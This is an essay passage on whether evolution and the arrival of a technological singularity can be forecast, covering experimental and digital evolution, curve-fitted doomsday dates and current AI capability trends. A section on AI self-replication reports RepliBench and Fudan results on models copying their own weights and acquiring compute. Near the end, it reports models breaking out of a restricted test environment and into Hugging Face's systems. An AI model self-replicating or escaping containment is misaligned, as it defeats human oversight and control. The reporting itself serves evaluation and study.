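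Citrate use evolved once in about 800,000 generations across all twelve flasks, so we could estimate that a population without citrate users has roughly a 1 per cent chance of evolving them in its next 10,000 generations. But an estimate based on one event could easily be several times too high or too low, and we can make it only because we already know which change to count. The fitness forecast is no use here. Lenski and colleagues had to leave the citrate-using population out of their test of the power law because their standard method of measuring fitness no longer worked on it. The most successful forecast in experimental evolution therefore applies only to populations that haven't undergone such a surprising change.

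### Programs that copy themselves

Computer programs can evolve much faster than bacteria, and their designers know every rule of the programs' environment. *From Idea to Reality* credits the Norwegian-Italian scientist Nils Aall Barricelli with the first experiments with evolving programs, which he ran in 1953 on the computer that von Neumann's group had built at Princeton.

Barricelli had begun on graph paper, with a row of squares that could hold whole numbers. At each step, a number's value set how many squares away it copied itself, to the right if it was positive and to the left if it was negative, so a 3 put another 3 three squares to the right. When two numbers landed on the same square, a different number appeared there, which counted as a mutation. The numbers reproduced, varied and competed for space, but Barricelli concluded that they would "never become anything more complex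 than plain numbers".

He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. Groups of numbers formed that reproduced together, repaired damage and suffered from parasites. By 1960 he had groups playing a simple game against each other for contested squares. Their play improved in several runs but not all, and in at least one run a parasite disrupted its host's further improvement.

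The ecologist Thomas Ray described a system of evolving programs called Tierra in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself in a computer's memory, and added random errors. When the memory filled up, the system deleted old and faulty programs to make room. Soon a program of 45 instructions appeared that had lost its copying routine and used its neighbours' routines instead. It was a parasite, so its numbers fell whenever hosts became scarce. Some hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved that made the parasites copy them.

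Nobody could have worked out the parasite's 45 instructions just by looking at Ray's original 80. But Barricelli had already seen parasites among his numbers, and biologists know that parasites are common in nature, so someone could have predicted that Tierra would produce some kind of parasite. Shorter programs also took less time to copy, so a forecaster had reason to expect the programs to shrink. They did, and eventually a program of 22 instructions could copy itself without a host.

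Selection in Avida, a later system based on similar ideas, could also reward programs for doing something other than copying themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) gave programs extra processing time for carrying out certain logical operations. The hardest was "equals", which compares two binary numbers and marks every position where their digits match. The programs had only one basic logical instruction and needed to use it at least five times to calculate "equals".

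In 50 populations the researchers rewarded eight simpler operations as well as "equals", and 23 of these populations evolved "equals". In another 50 they rewarded only "equals", and none evolved it. A program partway to "equals" gained no advantage in those populations, so selection did not favor it. When simpler operations earned rewards, programs that performed them spread, and later mutations could combine parts of those programs in new ways.

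In one successful population, the researchers traced the line of descent from the first program to the first one that could calculate "equals". It took 111 steps, 18 of which made the program worse at the time. Different populations took different routes, and no single simpler operation was essential. A forecaster who knew the reward scheme and these results could give a new population about an even chance of evolving "equals", but could not predict the exact program it would evolve.

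Avida's fitness curves resemble those of the bacteria. Wiser (2015) found the same power-law pattern in both the simplest and the most complex Avida environments he tested, and suggested that it might be a general feature of evolving systems. Two systems are too few to establish that, but Avida and the bacteria have almost nothing in common physically, so the similarity offers some hope of forecasting rates.

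Barricelli, Ray and the Avida researchers began with things that could already copy themselves, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with random programs that couldn't. They filled a computer's memory with about 131,000 random strings of 64 characters, written in a very simple programming language. At each step the computer joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and split it into two again. Although nothing rewarded copying, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over in about 40 per cent of runs within 16,000 rounds.

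The researchers could therefore estimate how often replicators would arise, but could not predict which run would produce them or when. The estimate doesn't apply to other languages. In a different minimal language, the researchers could write a replicator by hand, but none arose by itself in their experiments. Knowing that replicators can exist in a language is therefore not enough to predict whether any will arise.

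### Why novelty runs out

In *Computational Life*, more complex behaviour kept appearing after the first replicators took over. In most artificial systems, however, a burst of new forms gives way to small variations on old ones. Researchers call evolution open-ended when it keeps producing new kinds of things. In 1998, Mark Bedau and colleagues compared two artificial systems with the fossil record, using statistics on how long new components last and how widely they spread. They found continuing growth in adaptive novelty in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems.

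One likely reason is that artificial worlds often offer little to do. If a program succeeds only by copying itself quickly, it has little left to gain once it is short and efficient. Adding tasks postpones this limit but doesn't remove it. Avida's nine rewarded operations allow only 2⁹ = 512 combinations of abilities, and once a program can do all nine, it can increase its reward only by doing them faster. Barricelli's game had a similar limitation, because its rules stayed the same however the players evolved.

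In nature, organisms create new opportunities for one another, as fish did when they evolved swim bladders that worms could live in. Tierra's parasites also did this by making resistance useful. But a program in Tierra could affect its neighbours only in the few ways Ray had fixed in advance. Barricelli saw this problem and in 1987 proposed letting his creatures evolve structures, such as membranes, to control their own surroundings.

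Size may also matter. The Earth has had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, while Tierra began with room for several hundred programs. Some researchers therefore hope that a larger computer would be enough. Ray spread Tierra across a network of computers, but this did not produce the explosion of diversity he had hoped for. Nobody has shown whether a much larger system would keep evolving new forms or only take longer to stop.

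A nearly constant environment doesn't always prevent novelty. Lenski's bacteria have been fed almost the same food every day since 1988, yet they have kept adapting and have split into coexisting types, and one population has evolved the ability to eat another food. Their chemistry gives them far more ways to change than a program in Tierra has.

But better-adapted replicators aren't necessarily more complex. All twelve of Lenski's populations lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar that their medium doesn't contain. In 1967 Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman published an experiment in which they copied a virus's genetic material in test tubes. They supplied the enzyme needed for copying and repeatedly transferred some of the copies to a fresh tube. The molecules no longer had to infect anything, so those that copied fastest became the most common. After 74 transfers the molecules were 83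 per cent shorter.

Life as a whole has nevertheless produced increasingly complex organisms. Gould's *Full House* (1996) offers an explanation that doesn't require complexity to be an advantage. Life began near the minimum complexity possible for a living thing, so it had much more room to become complex than to become simple. Suppose many people start beside a wall they can't pass through, and each steps towards it or away from it at random. They will be about 8 steps from the wall on average after 100 steps, and about 80 after 10,000. The farthest person will be much farther away, though nobody was trying to leave. The most crowded spot will still be next to the wall, just as bacteria are still near the minimum complexity.

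So the experiments don't support the assumption that evolving machines would inevitably become more complex, let alone more intelligent. Complexity grew in Avida when the researchers rewarded each step towards it, and shrank in Tierra and the test tubes when selection favoured faster copying. To predict which would happen to self-copying machines, we would need to know which traits their surroundings favoured and whether those surroundings kept changing.

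### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Researchers have also begun to test whether AI systems could copy themselves. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a set of such tests called RepliBench. They divided replication into component skills, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files and keeping a copy running. They tested each skill separately in a controlled setting, using 86 tasks in 20 groups.

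The best model Black and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 when they counted only the hardest version of each task. The score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is an easy standard, because a model that succeeds on 7 per cent of single attempts has about a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. Black and colleagues concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

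Scores on separate skills are also a poor guide to whether a model can copy itself. If copying itself took 20 steps and the model had a 90 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete them all only about 12 per cent of the time. But a model that noticed its mistakes and tried again could do much better.

Models' success rate on the Institute's self-replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The Institute still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. Models have become considerably more capable since the report, so that judgement may not hold for the newest ones.

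Pan and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University tested the whole copying process in an easier setting. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, they gave two openly available models software tools and told them to replicate. One model produced a separate, running copy of itself in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent.

None of these results shows AI systems evolving. A model's weights are a file, and computers normally copy files exactly, so the copy in the Fudan experiment was the same model as the original, with no heritable variation for selection to act on. The tests also stopped once a copy was running or a task was complete, so they could not show whether some versions left more descendants than others. In Taylor and Dorin's terms, the tests measure whether a model could be a standard-replicator, not whether it would be an evo-replicator.

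Copies of an AI system could start to differ if they changed their own weights, instructions or stored notes and passed the changes on. To find out what selection would then do, researchers would have to follow many copies for many generations, save samples along the way, and test the descendants in competition with their ancestors, as Lenski's team does with bacteria. Until someone does this, forecasts about how self-copying AI systems would evolve have to rely on bacteria, much simpler programs and theory.

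## Can the date of the singularity be forecast?

People who put a date on the singularity usually extend a curve. They pick a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power a dollar buys, decide how much of it a singularity would take, and find the year when the curve reaches that level. The date depends heavily on which kind of curve they choose.

Suppose a quantity *x* grows according to

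d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *x*^(1+*e*).

Here *k* sets the pace and *e* measures how strongly growth feeds on itself (*e* is only a label, not the number 2.718). If *e* is zero, *x* grows by the same percentage every year and never becomes infinite. If *e* is positive, the percentage rises as *x* rises. Solving the equation for a starting value *x*₀ gives

*x*₀^(−*e*) − *x*^(−*e*) = *e* · *k* · *t*.

As *x* grows without limit, *x*^(−*e*) shrinks to zero, so *x* reaches infinity at *t* = 1/(*e* · *k* · *x*₀^*e*), which is called a finite-time singularity.

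With *x*₀ = 1 and *k* = 0.05 a year, the singularity arrives after 40 years if *e* is 0.5, after 80 years if *e* is 0.25, and never if *e* is zero. After the first ten years, *x* is 1.78, 1.71 or 1.65 respectively, so the fastest curve is only 8 per cent above the slowest. A forecaster whose measurements are off by a few per cent could fit all three curves to a decade of data and get two very different dates or no date at all.

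### Doomsday on a Friday

The best-known forecast of this kind concerned people, not machines. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population from the time of Christ to 1958. Fruit flies in a bottle multiply more slowly as they get crowded. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist, and his two students supposed that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population gets better at overcoming hazards and grows faster. Their best fit was

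*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99,

where *N* is the population and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. On that day τ is zero and the population is infinite. Each doubling takes about half the time remaining.

The date was a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* describes how hard it has been to tell whether von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, meant the article as a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. Whatever he intended, the formula fit the estimates well. They typically differed from it by about 7 per cent, and the margin of error on the date was only five and a half years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

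The formula's values compare with the United Nations' later estimates as follows:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades there were more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an update in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) summarizes an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the formula beat conventional population forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the population began to fall behind the formula's prediction only around 1993.

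But the growth *rate* had peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99/τ, which keeps rising. It gives 2.1 per cent for 1980, when the real rate was about 1.8, and 14 per cent for 2020, when the real rate was about 1. Anyone comparing the rates could have seen the formula failing more than ten years before the totals showed it.

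Von Foerster and colleagues were right that technology would keep most people fed, but birth rates fell even as living standards rose. Contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took jobs, and families moved to cities. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

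The margin of five and a half years reflected uncertainty in the formula's numbers, but not the chance that the formula would stop working. Dates from fitted curves generally have this problem, which more data doesn't necessarily solve. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* re-examined the claim with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023, and found that the runaway pattern began only around 1700 and that its extrapolated singularity falls in 2030, close to von Foerster's date. The curve describes that stretch of the past well, but there will be nothing like an infinite population in 2030.

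Like Hut, Sandberg reads an infinity in a model as a sign of a coming change of regime. Population growth did change regime, but the change came more than sixty years before the date in the formula, and it slowed growth. Someone who had read the date as a warning of *some* great transition in 2026 would have been wrong about both its timing and its direction.

### Choosing what to extrapolate

The historian Henry Adams had tried something similar half a century earlier. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he modeled a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction and later extended it to thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

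Adams got his dates by dividing history into phases, each lasting the square root of the one before. He supposed that a mechanical phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The next phase would then last about 17 years and the one after it about 4, which would bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the following phases would take 20 years and about four and a half, and the limit would come around 2025. Adams was right that moving the boundary by a century barely changed the length of the last phase, but it also moved the end date by about a century, and he could not determine from the historical record where the boundary was.

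Alexander Chislenko, who took part in the 1998 debate on Vinge's ideas, noticed that forecasters also keep changing what they measure. They first extrapolated population, and when that slowed, they turned to energy consumption, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. He thought it natural that people focus on whichever trend is about to peak, because it is the most exciting at the time and all earlier history looks like preparation for it. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

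A quantity shows little sign that it is about to peak. If *x* grows along an S-shaped logistic curve towards a ceiling *K*, its percentage growth rate is proportional to 1 − *x*/*K*. When *x* has reached 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 1 per cent, so the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, so the overall trend stays exponential. Vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then to microchips in this way. A trend could therefore outlast any one technology, but only if each replacement arrives in time. Passenger aircraft became much faster until the 1960s, and no successor to the jet engine has continued that trend.

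### The record of dates

Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 was wrong. Hans Moravec did better in *Mind Children*, but only on hardware, which he could extrapolate. He estimated that matching a human brain would take about ten trillion calculations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. Supercomputers passed it soon after 2000, but nobody had a program that could make them think like a person. Moravec couldn't say when human-level intelligence would arrive, because that also depended on software and on whether his estimate for the brain was right.

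In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. A range is more sensible than a single year, and his hasn't ended yet. Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that machines would reach human level by 2029 and that the singularity would follow in 2045. He has kept to both dates since.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, going back to 1950, that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made, and forecasts commonly differed by fifty years. They found little support for the popular suspicion that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age.

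A forecast 20 years ahead is close enough to interest people and far enough away that nobody will check it soon. That is a reason to distrust such forecasts, but it doesn't show that any particular one is false. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, everyone who predicted in 2012 that it would take 20 years will have been right, including those who were guessing.

### How quickly errors grow

Forecasts of technology costs have a better record. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), the economists François Lafond and J. Doyne Farmer, who also made the 1991 forecast of artificial organisms, studied the costs of 66 technologies. They treated the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift, so each year's change is the usual fall plus a random variation. They tested this model by forecasting from past years, using only the data available at the time, and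 comparing the forecasts with the actual costs.

In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in a forecast τ years ahead is

*K* · √(τ + τ²/*m*),

where *K* is the typical size of a year's luck and *m* is the number of years of past data. The first term under the root is the luck still to come. The second is there because the forecaster has had to estimate the drift from a limited record, and a wrong drift does more damage the further ahead she looks.

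Suppose the logarithm of a cost falls by an average of 0.1 a year, so that the cost falls by about 10 per cent, and each year's change typically differs from that average by 0.1. With ten years of data, the typical forecast error is 0.10 at one year ahead, 0.45 at ten years and 0.77 at twenty. Because average progress is 0.1 a year, a prediction of when the cost will reach a certain level could easily be wrong by one year, four and a half years or nearly eight years, respectively. The full model allows good and bad years to come in runs, which makes the errors larger.

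These forecasts are useful because they include a measure of uncertainty, which Farmer and Lafond found to be about right when they tested it on past data. But they only predict when something will reach a particular price. To turn that price into a date for the singularity, a forecaster also has to make Moravec's assumption about what it will buy.

### Where the trends stand now

Forecasters can now use measurements of what AI systems can do, as well as data on hardware. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave horizons of three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR has since lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion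 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onwards, but about every 89 days after the start of 2024. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, of the AI Futures Project, estimated a doubling time of four to four and a half months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

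Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would have to double seven times to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. It would get there in late 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, in mid-2028 if every four months, and around the end of 2029 if every 196 days. These dates are only two years apart, even though the fastest rate is more than twice the slowest.

This extrapolation makes the date look much more certain than it is. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, so the extrapolation extends beyond the range of reliable data. The tasks are mostly self-contained software work that a computer can mark, unlike a year in a real job. The extrapolation is also for a model that succeeds only half the time.

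The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. The highest score was about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* and its earlier tables. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A forecaster could therefore make a reasonable guess at the highest score in 2028, but nobody knows what score, if any, would amount to superintelligence.

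Other forecasts rely on judgement, and each is about a different event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked a panel of experts when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, it had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100. If it did happen by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier questions. The experts' two answers together imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, so their date for even odds must be later. The Institute also says recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

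On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median dates in late July 2026 were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". A weakly general system has to pass a conversation test, do well at two written exams and learn an old video game. The more demanding question also involves assembling a complicated model car, so robotics accounts for part of the four-year difference. Neither question is about a singularity.

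Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has forecast something closer to one. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that in May 2026 he saw a 30 per cent chance that an AI system would train a more powerful successor with no human involvement by 2027, and a roughly 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028. One of his reasons was a test at Anthropic in which models had to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Clark admitted that AI systems had not yet produced a new idea on the scale of the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

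### Why the forecasts are decades apart

Forecasters disagree partly because they use different thresholds. A system could train its successor in 2028 and still do worse than a good lawyer or architect, so Clark's forecast and the expert panel's could both be right. But people who agree on a definition still disagree about the date, often after looking at the same graphs.

Fisher and Severini explain this by arguing that the dispute is more philosophical than technical. They say "transformationalists" and "skeptics" differ mainly over whether intelligence needs a biological brain, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and the shape of technological history. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who attributed his worry about AI partly to being "mildly depressed". Their explanation works well for arguments about the distant future but less well for the next few years,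 because tests have already disproved the sceptical prediction that AI would never manage a day's programming, regardless of anyone's view of history.

The largest disagreement is about feedback, which *e* measured in the equation at the start. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer that produces von Foerster's runaway growth from two assumptions. More people have more ideas, so technology improves faster, and better technology supports more people. If doubling the level of technology doubles the population it can support, the population grows in proportion to its own square, and *e* is 1. This feedback ended when better technology stopped leading to more children.

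In an essay read on the SSC Podcast (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that runaway growth could return if people could spend money to build AI that does research. Sandberg gives a condition for this in a model in which the human population stays fixed. Let θ be the strength with which existing technology helps produce new technology, and β the strength with which invested capital does. Growth can reach infinity in finite time if θ + β is greater than 1, even if neither exceeds 1 alone, as when both are 0.6.

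The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the feedback will be strong enough. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that an intelligence explosion requires ability to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and that its supporters haven't given good enough reasons to expect this. Good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. A process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest step, so quicker thinking won't help much if every experiment takes a month. And multiplying computing power often produces only steady improvement. In chess, for example, each doubling adds a roughly similar number of rating points. Hanson made a related point in 1998, observing that better computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chips were also getting harder to design.

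However, progress in AI will slow down only if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than research capacity. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI, and doubling their ability doubles the research they complete each year. Suppose also that the first doubling takes one year. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it will take only three-quarters as long. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years, so something other than the difficulty of finding ideas would have to stop the process. If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, it will take 1.25 times as long, and the tenth will take more than seven years.

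Thorstad uses a result by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because chips went through about 21 doublings in that time. Since 18^(1/21) is about 1.15, each doubling took only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. If AI research were like this, and the assumption about research capacity held, progress would accelerate quickly. Thorstad's points about slow steps and small returns are stronger, because they are reasons to think that doubling a system's ability would not double the research it completes.

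Nobody has measured this well for AI systems that do research by themselves, because no system yet does all of the research. Past trends aren't enough to determine it, since people did nearly all the work behind them. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every measurement so far and still predict dates decades apart.

### Has it already begun?

Some people in the AI industry say the date has already passed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said so about 17 minutes into an episode of the podcast *Relentless* published on 25 July 2026 (Küstür, 2026, *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*). The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* quotes him as saying "we are now in the singularity, this is the moment". He was answering a question about what drove him and explaining how improbable all this had seemed ten years earlier. He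 didn't define the singularity or present evidence for it.

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he had similarly claimed that humanity was "past the event horizon". In physics, nobody can tell from local measurements that they are crossing an event horizon. Its position depends on what falls into the black hole later, so locating it exactly requires knowing the future. If the comparison holds, Altman could not have known that we had crossed one. He also predicted that, beyond this horizon, AI systems would produce new scientific insights in 2026 and robots doing physical work would be commonplace by 2027. Those are ordinary forecasts that people can check, and someone who believed in Vinge's opaque wall could not justify making them.

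Clark made a more careful case on 17 October 2026, in a lecture in Bangkok during the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The text, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), includes the sentence "The singularity is here". He describes the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and says that 2026 has brought convincing evidence that it has begun. His evidence includes solutions that AI systems have proposed to old mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI can operate remotely. He adds that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

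These examples show that AI contributes to research, sometimes important research. They don't show that science as a whole has accelerated, and Clark mostly describes that as something to expect in the coming years. Writing ten times as much code also doesn't mean making ten times as many discoveries. Altman and Clark know more than most people about what their companies' systems can do, but both companies benefit if investors and governments believe that AI is about to transform the world.

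One could test Clark's version by checking whether measures of results, such as confirmed discoveries or successful drugs, take less time to double each time. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. If *e* is 0.5, each takes about 71 per cent as long as the last, so three or four doublings would show the difference clearly. METR's shorter doubling times since 2024 are some evidence that AI progress itself is accelerating, but the time horizon measures what AI systems can do in tests, not how fast science is advancing.

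Economic growth offers a slower test. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* reports that Clark's lecture included an extreme scenario in which the American economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is about 9.4 per cent a year for four years. This rate would be extraordinary after inflation, but less so if the figures include inflation, since growth of 5 per cent a year would bring the total to about $37 trillion. Slow growth wouldn't refute Clark, because an invention can take decades to affect the whole economy.

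None of these tests would show that change had escaped human control or understanding, which is part of what "singularity" usually means. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) points out that Altman's remark doesn't confirm that OpenAI has built a general intelligence or a system that can improve itself endlessly. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) notes that he made the remark days after his company's models had, on their own, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. During a security test with some of the usual safeguards reduced, the models got out of a restricted environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. People lost control of the models for a time, but they found out what had happened and moved to contain them. A stronger test would be whether people could still stop or redirect AI development once they decided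 to, and whether independent experts could explain how the newest systems were made.

Clark's forecast from May is easier to check than his claim from October, because he specified an event and a date. If an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help by the end of 2028, outsiders could confirm it from the records. If none does, his estimate will look worse but won't be refuted, since he gave that outcome a 40 per cent chance.
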